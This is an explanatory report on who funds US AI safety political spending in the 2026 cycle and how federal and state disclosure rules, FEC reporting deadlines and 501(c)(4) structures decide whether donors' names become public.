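# Donor disclosure and anonymity in AI safety political giving

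## Who funds AI safety politics, and through which channels

AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced artificial intelligence. In politics, the term means support for binding safeguards on the companies that develop AI. Supporters have funded research and policy work for years, but they didn't build organizations to spend heavily on US congressional races over AI until the 2025-2026 election cycle. Some of their money goes directly to candidates, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes those donors' names and employers online in campaign finance reports. Some goes to nonprofits that generally don't have to disclose their donors to the public.

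### Why safety advocates began to fund elections

At the least, they want lawmakers to require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with some public authority checking on them. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both impose duties of this kind. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026).

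The other side organized first. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that may raise unlimited sums for election spending that it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, as Stan explained in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its model came from the cryptocurrency industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how that worked in 2024: the industry built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules it preferred, and gave to allies and possible allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, the main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, took credit almost at once, as White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, recalls. (Brown won his way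 back into the Senate in November 2026 against $64 million of crypto spending, but nobody knew that in 2025.)

A fund like this can work without spending much, because legislators who expect an attack may keep quiet. In an interview for *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and gives to candidates of both parties, cited this as the reason for starting to make political donations over AI. Eliosoff had watched Leading the Future's early fundraising and did not want a repeat of 2024. Other donors told Curi that they worried more about industry money silencing candidates than about party or particular policies.

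The safety side responded to Leading the Future with a fund that promises to support politicians. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the advocacy group Public First Action, said in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Donors and organizers are describing their own motives here, and standing up to a bully sounds better than wanting influence. But the timing is consistent with their account, since Public First launched months after Leading the Future, with the stated goal of countering it.

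### Four channels for a political gift

A donor who wants to help a candidate, or a cause with candidates attached to it, has four main routes.

| Channel | Limit for an individual donor, 2026 | Does the donor's name become public? | May the money support a candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election; the primary and the general election count separately | Yes, above a small threshold | Yes, directly |
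| Traditional PAC | $5,000 per year | Yes, above a small threshold | Yes; the PAC can give to campaigns, within limits of its own |
| Super PAC | None | Yes, above a small threshold | Yes, but only through independent expenditures |
| 501(c)(4) group | None | Generally no | To some extent; electing candidates may not be the group's main activity |

A political action committee (PAC) raises and spends money on elections and reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). An independent expenditure is spending, usually on ads, that expressly supports or opposes a candidate and isn't coordinated with any campaign. A 501(c)(4) group is a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit that may lobby without limit. Hard money is money given directly to a campaign.

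Because of contribution limits, it takes about 143 people, each giving a candidate the maximum for both the primary and the general election, to match one $1 million check to a super PAC. But campaigns get more out of each dollar, because the candidate decides how to use it and broadcasters must sell candidates airtime at their lowest rates in the weeks before an election.

The available routes also depend on who the donor is. An individual can use all four. A company may not give its own funds to a federal campaign or a traditional PAC, which leaves super PACs and nonprofits. Tax law forbids a charitable foundation from supporting or opposing any candidate, but it can pay for research and some kinds of policy advocacy.

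A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit as the donor but not the people who funded the nonprofit. This is commonly called "dark money," a critical term that Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) applies to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from.

### The organizations

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is the largest group on the safety side. It was founded by two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart. Stewart's case for the group extends well beyond preventing catastrophe to protecting children, defending American workers and keeping the most advanced technology away from China. The group funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First,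 which works with both.

Koltai (2026) reviewed FEC filings shortly before the November election for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to the Democratic arm, $7.9 million to the Republican arm and $1 million to the bipartisan arm. The bipartisan committee had paid out $4.4 million, nearly all of it to the two party arms. Since the nonprofit had given it only $1 million, most of its money must have come from elsewhere.

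Leading the Future has the opposite structure, with a super PAC at the top that takes in the large gifts and passes money down to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. By Koltai's count, the super PAC had paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million to each group. The network also has a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI. The difference in structure affects disclosure, because FEC reports name the super PAC's donors, whereas gifts to the nonprofit at the top of the Public First network can stay private.

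Both networks tailor their ads to the party they are addressing. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The Public First arms ran similarly tailored ads in Texas for one Republican and one Democrat. None of these four ads mentions AI. To learn their purpose, a viewer would have had to look up which group paid for them and then who funded that group.

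Several smaller organizations work alongside the two networks. Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million across a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) group by mid-October, according to Curi. It opposes some Democrats as well as Republicans, and other Democrats have warned that this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. Tomorrow Together, a PAC that backs supporters of rules for AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks in *AISN #85* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Six wins are little evidence of the money's effect unless the races were close. On the other side, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported in April 2026 that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to grade members of Congress on their support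 for President Trump's AI agenda and use the grades to choose its targets.

### The donors

AI researchers are an unusual group of donors because some of them fund efforts to regulate their own employers. Curi's account includes a researcher at OpenAI and another at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Defending Our Values' reports for the first quarter of 2026 list gifts from employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and of the software company Adobe. Axios put these gifts at between $1,000 and $100,000. Only gifts near the bottom of that range would have been legal if made to a candidate.

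Other wealthy donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to the Public First side, and investors such as Eliosoff. Many early donors to AI safety came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Eliosoff is active in its New York community.

Anthropic is by far the most important corporate funder of AI safety politics. It gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026, and by November its total had reached $40 million, according to Koltai. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. The money can still pay for lobbying and public campaigns about AI policy, and it may free other donors' money for races, so the condition limits Anthropic's role in the elections but does not entirely remove it.

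Foundations support the movement indirectly. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy with close ties to many top AI executives, has funded AI safety groups for years. That money pays for organizations and experts that argue for regulation, but tax law bars foundation grants to the candidates who take up their case.

### How much money each side has raised and spent

Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on 2026 races by mid-October, according to an analysis that Axios obtained and Curi reported. This is the best single figure for the safety side, and it is broader than any count of super PACs alone because it includes individuals' gifts as well as organizations' spending.

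Public First Action announced on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic's second $20 million gift came later and brings the total above $100 million, but if Anthropic's condition covers both gifts, $40 million of that was never available for elections. Outsiders can use FEC reports to trace only the $24.3 million that the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs.

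The super PAC Leading the Future began with about $100 million, and by April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. According to Koltai, who cites FEC filings, its main backers gave $125 million. The main backers are OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's two founders. Stan, citing WIRED's reporting, wrote on November 5 that the super PAC was ending the cycle with just over $20 million.

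Those numbers do not fit together well. If $125 million came in and about $52 million went out, more than $70 million should have remained. Late spending is unlikely to explain a gap of $50 million, since the network spent only about $10 million on the whole general election. The larger totals may include promised money that never arrived. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. That would account for about half of the gap.

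AI super PACs in both camps spent a combined $79 million on elections for 68 House and Senate seats, according to the latest total from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White maintains. An article by White puts spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Because both figures come from White, their agreement does little more than check the arithmetic.

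Sledge's analysis of FEC records found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Stan's figures for the Bores race are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First in support. By either count, the race was the most expensive fight of the cycle between the two networks. Bores lost, although by Stan's figures Public First, on the safety side, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

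What it lost is less clear, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In the same article, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation group Encode AI, argued that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future's attacks produced a backlash. Backlash may well explain some of that rise, but $15 million of friendly advertising also helps a candidate, and Calvin is not a neutral judge.

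The apparent size of each side also depends on where one puts Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups by late September. It treated Anthropic's gifts as industry money, along with those of OpenAI's leaders. The total is a fair measure of how much AI wealth goes into politics, but it is of little use for working out how much is for regulation and how much against, because it combines donors who are paying to defeat each other's candidates.

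All of these totals will change, because the early November figures come from reports that committees filed before the election. The FEC's post-election reports, due on December 3, cover the final weeks of the campaign and run through November 23.

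## How a gift to a candidate or PAC becomes a public record

Anyone who donates through a campaign's website fills in a form with their name, address, employer and occupation. The campaign collects these details because it must report them to the FEC once the donor's gifts pass a low threshold. PACs and super PACs have the same duty. The FEC must put each report online within 48 hours of receiving it.

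### The $200 rule

A committee must itemize an individual's contributions, listing each one with the donor's details, once they total more than $200. A candidate's campaign totals them over the whole election cycle, which lasts two years for a House seat and six for a Senate seat. Every other committee restarts the count each January, under the regulation in eCFR's *Uniform reporting of receipts*. So a House campaign must name someone who gives it $150 in 2025 and $100 in 2026, but a PAC that gets the same two gifts doesn't have to. Each committee counts only the gifts it receives, so a donor could write $200 checks to ten campaigns and none of them would have to name the donor.

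The committee itemizes the gift that takes the donor past $200 and every later one. Earlier gifts don't need their own entries, but each entry includes the donor's running total, so a reader can calculate the sum of the earlier gifts by subtraction. Committees may choose to name smaller donors too. The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the news publication Transformer's database of FEC reports, lists a person who gave the Public First super PAC $150.

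An entry lists the donor's name, mailing address, employer and occupation, the date and amount of the gift, and the donor's running total. Campaigns also mark whether the money is for the primary or the general election, according to the FEC's *Individual contributions*, a guide for campaign treasurers.

When a donor leaves the employer line blank, the committee must show that it made "best efforts" to get the information, a standard that the FEC's *Best efforts to document receipts* sets out in detail. The original appeal for money must ask for the information conspicuously. If the donor doesn't provide it, the committee must ask again within 30 days of receiving the gift, in a message that doesn't ask for more money. If the donor still doesn't answer, the committee must report whatever information it has in its own records or its earlier reports from the same cycle, so the employer may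 still appear. A committee that takes these steps has complied with the law even if the entry is incomplete.

### What a search turns up

The FEC's searchable database contains less information than the reports. According to *Individual Contributions*, an FEC page about the database, it gives each donor's name, occupation or employer, city and state, along with the date, amount and committee. That list doesn't include the street address, but the FEC also posts the reports, which show the full mailing address, so the omission hides a donor's address only from the most casual search.

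The address need not be a home. For Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the Public First super PAC listed a private mailbox.

People can search by employer as well as by name, which is how reporters and trackers total the donations from each AI company's staff. They can also combine filters, for example to find everyone who listed the same employer and gave to the same campaign.

### Why a $3 gift through ActBlue is public

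The $200 threshold does not keep donors anonymous if they give through ActBlue, the main platform for small donations to Democrats. ActBlue is legally a conduit, which means it receives money that donors have earmarked for a particular campaign and forwards it. eCFR's *Earmarked contributions* requires a conduit to report the name and mailing address of every such donor, whatever the amount. The conduit must also report the donor's employer and occupation, but only when a single gift exceeds $200. ActBlue's *The Small-dollar Donor's Guide to FEC Filings* says the platform itemizes every gift to federal candidates and organizations, and presents this as a way for donors to check that their money arrived.

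WinRed, the Republican counterpart, is in the same position. According to its help page for campaigns, all contributions through the platform are earmarked, and both the conduit and the recipient must report them. WinRed has asked the FEC to change the rule. In its petition, as the FEC summarized it, WinRed said that most of its contributions are under $25, many are as low as a dollar, and it must itemize every one.

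The result is hard to defend logically. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), filed in one lawsuit against the rule, contrasts a $3 online donation, which becomes a public record, with a $175 check handed to a member of Congress, which does not. The courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In a similar case brought by the donor Tony McDonald, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a dismissal on March 2, 2026, because the lower court lacked jurisdiction, according to the FEC's summary. The appeals court refused a rehearing in June, so the rule remains in effect.

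Conduit reporting doesn't cover every online donation, since moving money from a donor to a campaign does not by itself make a payment processor a conduit. Public First's super PAC uses an ordinary processor, Anedot, and the PAC's report for the second quarter of 2026 includes three processing fees. Two are for $200.30, which matches a fee of 4% plus 30 cents on each of the two $5,000 gifts in the report. The third is for $2.30, which by the same formula belongs to a $50 gift, but the report lists no $50 donor. If that person had given through ActBlue, which is a conduit, their name would be online.

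### One donor, four gifts

Suppose an engineer at an AI company supports a House candidate in New York's June 23, 2026 primary and makes the following contributions. The dates come from the FEC's *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)* and the regular filing calendar.

| Gift | Where the engineer's name appears | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| March 10: $150 check to the campaign | Nowhere; the money is part of an unitemized total | April 15 |
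| April 20: $150 to the campaign through ActBlue | ActBlue's monthly report, then the campaign's pre-primary report | May 20, then June 11 |
| June 8: $3,500 directly to the campaign | A special 48-hour notice, then the campaign's quarterly report | June 10, then July 15 |
| June 8: $50,000 to a super PAC that files quarterly | The super PAC's quarterly report | July 15 |

At first, the public can't see the check. The ActBlue gift brings the engineer's total with the campaign to $300, so the campaign has to itemize that gift as well. The campaign's entry lists the engineer's employer and occupation, which ActBlue could have left out for a gift of that size. It also lists the $300 running total, which reveals the earlier check.

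The next $3,500 brings the total to $3,800, which is over the $3,500 limit for one election. The engineer therefore has to designate at least $300 for the general election, and the campaign's report will show the split. If the candidate then lost the primary, the campaign would normally have to return the $300. The refund would appear as a new entry in the part of the report that covers spending, and the original entry would remain.

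By late July, a search for the engineer's name would find four entries. Two of them are the same $150 gift, which ActBlue and the campaign each reported. Their dates may differ because a conduit has up to ten days to forward a gift. Adding up the entries would give $53,800, which is the correct total only because the duplicate offsets the missing check.

### The gap before a vote

Campaigns and many PACs report quarterly in an election year, with deadlines on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 31. PACs can choose to file monthly instead, with each report due on the 20th of the following month. In a year without regular federal elections, PACs that haven't chosen monthly filing report only twice, so a gift made on July 1, 2025 could go undisclosed until January 31, 2026.

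An extra report is due 12 days before an election, but it only covers the period up to the 20th day before. For most of the remaining time, candidates must report any contribution of $1,000 or more within 48 hours, but super PACs don't have to. A PAC that files quarterly must file the pre-election report only if it has made contributions or expenditures in that election that it hasn't yet reported, so a PAC that just passes money to another PAC doesn't have to file one.

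Amodei's $1 million gift shows how much time this can add. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) dates the gift to May 4, as does a tracker by White's publication, Citation Needed. That was 50 days before Alex Bores's primary in New York. The FEC received the report at 11:10 p.m. on July 15, the day it was due and 22 days after Bores lost. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported the gift the next afternoon.

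Public First had started passing the money on long before then. It began the quarter with about $446,000, and between May 22 and June 3 it sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC, which was running ads for Bores. Its report lists no large gift before June 8 other than Amodei's, so at least $850,000 of that $1.3 million must have come from him. Public First sent another $2 million on June 12, after a series of large gifts from employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

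Jobs and Democracy PAC filed a pre-primary report covering April 1 to June 3, according to its letter to the FEC, *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026). But that report would name Public First as the donor, not Public First's own donors. To find them, a voter needed Public First's report, and it hadn't yet filed one for that period. Its July report starts on April 1, and each report has to begin where the last one ended, so Public First can't have filed anything in between. Transformer's tracker shows no independent expenditures by Public First, which would explain why it owed no pre-primary report.

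Spending becomes public much faster. On June 10, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported $421,789 in digital and television advertising for Bores that had begun the day before. New Yorkers could see the candidate, the amount and the advertising firm, but not the donors. (This fast reporting isn't perfect either. The FEC questioned whether the group had filed some of its 48-hour spending reports on time, and the group answered that it had tightened its procedures.)

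Amodei's gift was the clearest evidence available that Anthropic's leadership was paying for election work, but it became public too late for anyone voting in the primary. Anthropic's $20 million gift to the parent nonprofit had been public since February, but that money could not be used for elections, and Amodei's gift had no such condition on record. A defender of the current calendar might still argue that voters missed little, because Anthropic's gift was already public and Amodei's was a small part of the money behind Bores. Jobs and Democracy got nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

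If Public First had filed monthly, its report for May would have been due on June 20, three days before the vote. That report would not have covered gifts that arrived in June, including $999,900 from an Anthropic employee on June 8. A $3,500 check to Bores's campaign that same day would have required a notice within 48 hours.

The general election had a similar gap. Pre-election reports covered gifts through October 14, so PACs had until December 3 to name people who gave between October 15 and Election Day, November 3.

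### Errors in the record

The FEC publishes what committees send it, and committees mostly rely on what donors type. Transformer warns users of its tracker that filers occasionally list the wrong employer. The best-efforts rule can cause this error, because a committee that gets no answer from a donor has to use older records. Someone who has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic since an earlier gift could still be listed under OpenAI.

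Names also don't reliably identify donors. The published records don't include an ID number for each person, so two people with the same name in the same city can look like one donor, and one person who sometimes uses a middle initial can look like two. When a couple gives by check from a joint account, the committee normally reports whoever signed it. A few names may be fictitious, because a committee may add up to ten made-up donors to each report to catch anyone who misuses the list. This practice is called salting, and the FEC keeps the list of fake names confidential.

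Readers also make mistakes, most often by confusing a donor's employer with the donor. The Washington Examiner's article describes a $5,000 contribution to Public First as coming from OpenAI, but the filing shows that it came from a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The difference matters because OpenAI's president is a main funder of the opposing network.

A donor who finds an error has to ask the committee to file an amended report. The FEC then updates its database, but the original report stays public, as the FEC's *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018) explains.

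### Who may use the data, and for how long

Federal law prohibits anyone from selling information about individual donors taken from FEC reports, or using it to solicit contributions or for other commercial purposes. The ban covers charitable appeals as well as political ones, so an AI safety nonprofit could not lawfully take the names of Public First's donors from the FEC's website and write to them asking for money.

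The FEC has applied the ban to less obvious cases. In *AO 2021-05*, an advisory opinion, it concluded that a company could not score lists of voters using their donation histories and those of similar people. It has also told a tax-exempt advocacy group that the group may not use the reports to contact donors. Newspapers, books and similar publications may still print donors' names as long as their main purpose isn't commercial or to raise money, and academic researchers may use the data too.

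These limits do little for a donor worried about exposure rather than junk mail. They don't stop a colleague, a journalist or a political opponent from looking the donor up, and it is doubtful at best that they restrict an employer who checks job applicants. They also don't bind the committee that received the gift, which may rent or sell its own donor list.

In practice, the records stay public indefinitely. McDonald's suit concerned a $50 gift from 2023 and a $1 gift from 2019, according to the FEC's *Motion for Summary Affirmance* (2025). McDonald asked the court to have such entries taken down, but the court dismissed the suit and they stayed up. The FEC proposed a procedure for redacting some donors' details in December 2024, but donors today should assume that entries are permanent. When the Washington Examiner reported on Amodei's $1 million, it could also report that Amodei had given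 $5,000 to a Biden fundraising committee in 2020, while still a vice president at OpenAI.

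## How 501(c)(4) groups keep donors' names private, and where names still come out

If Amodei had given the $1 million to the nonprofit Public First Action instead of one of its super PACs, no public record would have had to name the donor. Donors to 501(c)(4) groups can stay anonymous because of a gap between two agencies' rules, not because of any single law. The IRS collects reports from these groups but isn't allowed to publish their donors' names. Most of the groups also don't have to report their donors to the FEC, which would publish the names.

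### What the tax return shows

A sizable 501(c)(4) group files Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The form covers income, spending and officers, and anyone can ask the group or the IRS for a copy. An attachment, Schedule B, lists the contributions of anyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. Tax law keeps contributors' names and addresses out of the public copy, except for private foundations and "527" political organizations, a tax category that includes PACs and super PACs. Contribution amounts are public unless they would identify the donor.

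Until 2018, 501(c)(4) groups had to tell the IRS who their large donors were, and the IRS blacked out the names before releasing a return. A federal court in Montana restored this requirement in July 2019 because the IRS had dropped it without first asking for public comment. The IRS then asked for comments, received 8,387, and dropped the requirement again in May 2020 (*Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations*, 2020). A 501(c)(4) group now reports the size of each large gift but not who made it. It must keep the names in its own files in case the IRS examines it.

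After the 2020 rule, 501(c)(4) groups no longer had to report their donors' names to the IRS, which already kept those names from the public. The IRS argued that it could still ask for names during an examination, and that it had accidentally released some in the past. Opponents replied that names help the agency decide whom to examine, and that foreign money in elections would be harder to detect without them. On foreign money, the IRS answered that Congress had not put it in charge of campaign finance law and that confidentiality rules generally prevent it from giving donors' names to the agencies that are. So the FEC could rarely have used the names before 2020 either.

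The return also arrives late. It is due four and a half months after the group's fiscal year ends, and the group can get six more months by asking. A group that started in the fall of 2025 and uses the calendar year could wait until mid-November 2026, after the election, to file its first return, which would cover only a few weeks. Its 2026 return might not appear until November 2027.

That return will show where some of the money went. On another attachment, Schedule C, the group must name every political organization it paid and the amount, according to Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report. This adds little about payments to a federal super PAC, which will have reported them to the FEC long before.

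### How much election work is allowed

The statute requires a 501(c)(4) group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. A 1959 Treasury regulation softens this to "primarily" and adds that campaigning for or against candidates does not count as social welfare. In rulings from 1967 and 1981, the IRS concluded that a group may do some campaign work if that isn't its primary activity. Lobbying for legislation, however, may be a group's only activity.

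No statute or regulation defines "primary" for these groups. The usual figure of about half rests on much weaker authority, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In 2015 the IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, remarked that a group was safe if it spent less than 49% of its money on politics, and IRS training materials had suggested a similar limit. The IRS was working on a definition at the time, but Congress has since used spending bills to forbid it from issuing one.

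The IRS no longer defends the 49% figure. In the case of Freedom Path, an advocacy group that had spent heavily on a Utah Senate race in 2012, it argued that the real limit is significantly lower but declined to give a number. The court held in September 2025 that the standards were too vague for the IRS to use against Freedom Path, but it didn't grant the group its exemption because neither side had offered a workable test. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, note that the old framework still applies to other groups, though they may now bring similar challenges. At a hearing in May 2026, the government still opposed a bright-line test, according to Glover (2026), in *US Asks Court To Reject Bright-Line IRS Political Activity Test*.

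The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted a stricter reading in 2024, ruling that one substantial purpose other than social welfare can disqualify a group. That case concerned a health care organization, and Chung notes that few courts have worked out what the stricter reading would mean for political activity. Besides spending, the IRS can consider how staff and volunteers use their time and what the group uses its buildings and equipment for. A group that spends 45% of its budget on elections is therefore following custom but can't be sure it is within the law.

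The limit on campaigning matters to donors because a group that makes campaigning its primary activity belongs in the 527 category, where groups must disclose their donors.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic's gift can't pay for federal election work, but the gift could still free other donors' money for races because of the limit on political spending. If that spending must stay below half of the total, a nonprofit that spent $40 million of restricted money on public education and policy work could spend almost $40 million from other donors on campaigns. Without the restricted money, it would have to divide the other donors' gifts between that work and campaigns.

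The FEC uses its own test to decide whether a group is a "political committee" and must report all its donors above the $200 threshold. A group qualifies if it raises or spends more than $1,000 on federal elections in a year and its "major purpose" is to elect or defeat candidates. The Supreme Court added the second condition in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to protect groups that mainly discuss issues. The FEC applies it case by case, with no fixed percentage. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that critics sometimes argue that particular 501(c)(4) groups should have to register. Passing the IRS test doesn't settle whether a group must register, because the two agencies count different activities. For example, the IRS counts work on a governor's race as campaign activity, but that race is not a federal election.

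### From donor to advertisement

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group for its general work. The group later gives $400,000 to a super PAC, which spends it on ads for a House candidate.

| Step | Public record | Names in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives $1 million to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's Form 990, often a year or more later | The nonprofit; the gift appears as an amount without a name |
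| Nonprofit gives $400,000 to the super PAC | The super PAC's next regular FEC report | The nonprofit, as the donor |
| Super PAC buys the ads | A report within 24 or 48 hours, and the notice in the ad itself | The super PAC, the candidate and the firm it paid |

When a donor gives to a 501(c)(4) that then funds a super PAC, each group can fill in its forms completely and honestly without naming the donor. In *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that a super PAC's donor list "reveals little" in such a case. The lawsuit concerned Crossroads GPS, a Republican-aligned 501(c)(4) that had spent more than $100 million on its own election ads and given more than $75 million to other groups that ran such ads, without naming one contributor to the FEC.

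Finding the nonprofit's bank transfer wouldn't identify a donor, because the $400,000 came out of pooled donations. If ten people had each given $1 million, no one could say whose money paid for the ads.

### Gifts meant for elections

A nonprofit that buys election ads itself must disclose more. The law changed because of a fundraiser that Crossroads GPS co-hosted in Tampa in 2012. Karl Rove, an adviser to the group, told guests that a donor would give $3 million to help elect Josh Mandel, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, and wanted others to match it. The appeal raised another $1.3 million. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Crossroads should have named these donors.

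Under an FEC rule from 1980, a nonprofit had to name only people who gave to pay for the particular ad it was reporting. The donor in Ohio wanted Mandel to win but, as far as the FEC's lawyers could tell, had not chosen a particular ad to fund. The commissioners split 3-3 and dismissed the complaint. CREW sued, and a district court threw out the rule in August 2018. The D.C. Circuit agreed two years later, holding that the statute requires a group that spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures to name everyone whose contributions total more than $200, even if they had no specific ad in mind.

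"Contribution" here means money given to influence a federal election, so a gift for AI policy research would not count. Under guidance the FEC (2018) issued after the first ruling, a nonprofit must name donors who gave for political purposes during the reporting period and mark which of them gave to support independent expenditures.

A nonprofit can lawfully avoid this duty by leaving all such ads to its super PACs, because the duty to file applies only to groups that buy the ads themselves. If it does buy ads, it may still not have to name every donor. Lawyers at TRSG (2020) advised clients that the duty appears to cover only gifts received in the same quarter as the ads. On that reading, a donor who gives on June 30 for ads that run in July stays anonymous.

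The FEC also hasn't reliably enforced the duty to disclose donors where it does apply. Five days after the 2018 ruling, Heritage Action, a conservative 501(c)(4), announced that it would spend $2.5 million on 12 congressional candidates. Its director said publicly that the group was telling donors that any money above its budget could go into those races. It later reported about $1.56 million of independent expenditures on a single form and listed no donors. The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, which requires four votes. The commissioners first split 3-3. Later attempts failed despite majorities of 3-2 and 3-1 in favor, as the FEC's *MUR #7516* records, and the case ended with no penalty.

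Two Democratic commissioners, Broussard and Weintraub, called the law clear in their *Statement of Reasons* and quoted the appeals court's remark that groups would have to disclose "nearly all" contributions. Three Republicans, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, answered in their own *Statement of Reasons* that nobody had defined what it means to give for a "political purpose", such as whether the donor must state that purpose or whether it is enough that the fundraising letter mentioned elections. They also cited a backlog of cases and a deadline that was about to expire.

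The Republicans were right that the question was open. The court expressly declined to settle the exact scope of the duty, and its "nearly all" remark comes from a passage about whether Crossroads had the right to appeal. But Heritage Action looks like an easy case under almost any definition, given what its director said it was telling donors. In June 2022 the commission deleted the invalid rule. According to the FEC's *Reporting Independent Expenditures* (2022), commissioners had tried to agree on new wording but could not get four votes, so no new definition replaced it.

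Groups can also try to disclaim a donor's stated wishes. In 2016 Freedom Vote, a 501(c)(4), received $500,000 from a donor who said it was meant to help re-elect Senator Rob Portman of Ohio. CREW's *The inside story of how the FEC investigated a dark money group* describes how the group kept the money and sent a lawyer-written letter saying its policy was not to accept contributions earmarked for or against candidates. The IRS audited Freedom Vote after CREW's complaint, and the group paid a penalty and closed. Donors who want to stay anonymous therefore have a reason to say as little as possible about how they hope the group will use their money.

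### The ban on straw donors

The statute begins, "No person shall make a contribution in the name of another person". It also forbids anyone from knowingly lending their name for this purpose or knowingly accepting such a contribution. "Person" includes companies and nonprofits. If a donor gives a nonprofit $1 million on the understanding that it will pass the money to a super PAC, the donor is the true contributor, and the super PAC should name them as such in its report.

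Most gifts to a 501(c)(4) don't break this law, because the group really does decide how to use them. The difficulty is telling the two apart from outside. A nonprofit that receives $1 million on Monday and gives a super PAC $1 million on Tuesday looks suspicious, but the crucial evidence is usually a private conversation. (The best-known recent prosecution, over donations by executives of the crypto exchange FTX, mostly involved individuals' names and had inside witnesses.)

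FEC commissioners have also disagreed about what an investigator must prove. Midpage's summary of *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2018) describes complaints about private companies that gave super PACs $1 million or more, allegedly on someone else's behalf. The FEC's lawyers wanted to investigate several of them, but the commissioners deadlocked. Those who blocked the cases proposed asking in future cases whether someone had deliberately funneled the money through the company. That test depends on intent, which is hard to show without an investigation. In a May 2026 court filing, CREW (2026) argued that three commissioners had misread the straw donor standard in another dismissed case.

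### State laws that trace the money

Some states require groups to trace money past the most recent giver. Arizona voters passed the strongest version, Proposition 211, in 2022. It applies to groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in other races, during an election cycle. These groups must identify the original source of any money above $5,000, meaning the person or business that earned it. If the money came through other organizations, those organizations must supply the names, so adding another nonprofit to the chain doesn't hide the original source.

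The Arizona law also lets donors opt out of funding campaign advertising. Before a group uses a donor's money for this purpose, it must tell the donor and allow 21 days to refuse. If the donor refuses, their name stays private and the group must spend the money on something else. This addresses one of the main complaints about disclosure, that a person who supported a group's research might see their name attached to an attack ad. Opponents have challenged the law in state and federal court.

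California requires a nonprofit that spends enough on state campaigns to register and report donors. The nonprofit starts with its most recent gifts and works backward until the total covers its political spending, leaving out donors who prohibited political use of their money. Many political ads must also name the committee's three largest funders of $50,000 or more.

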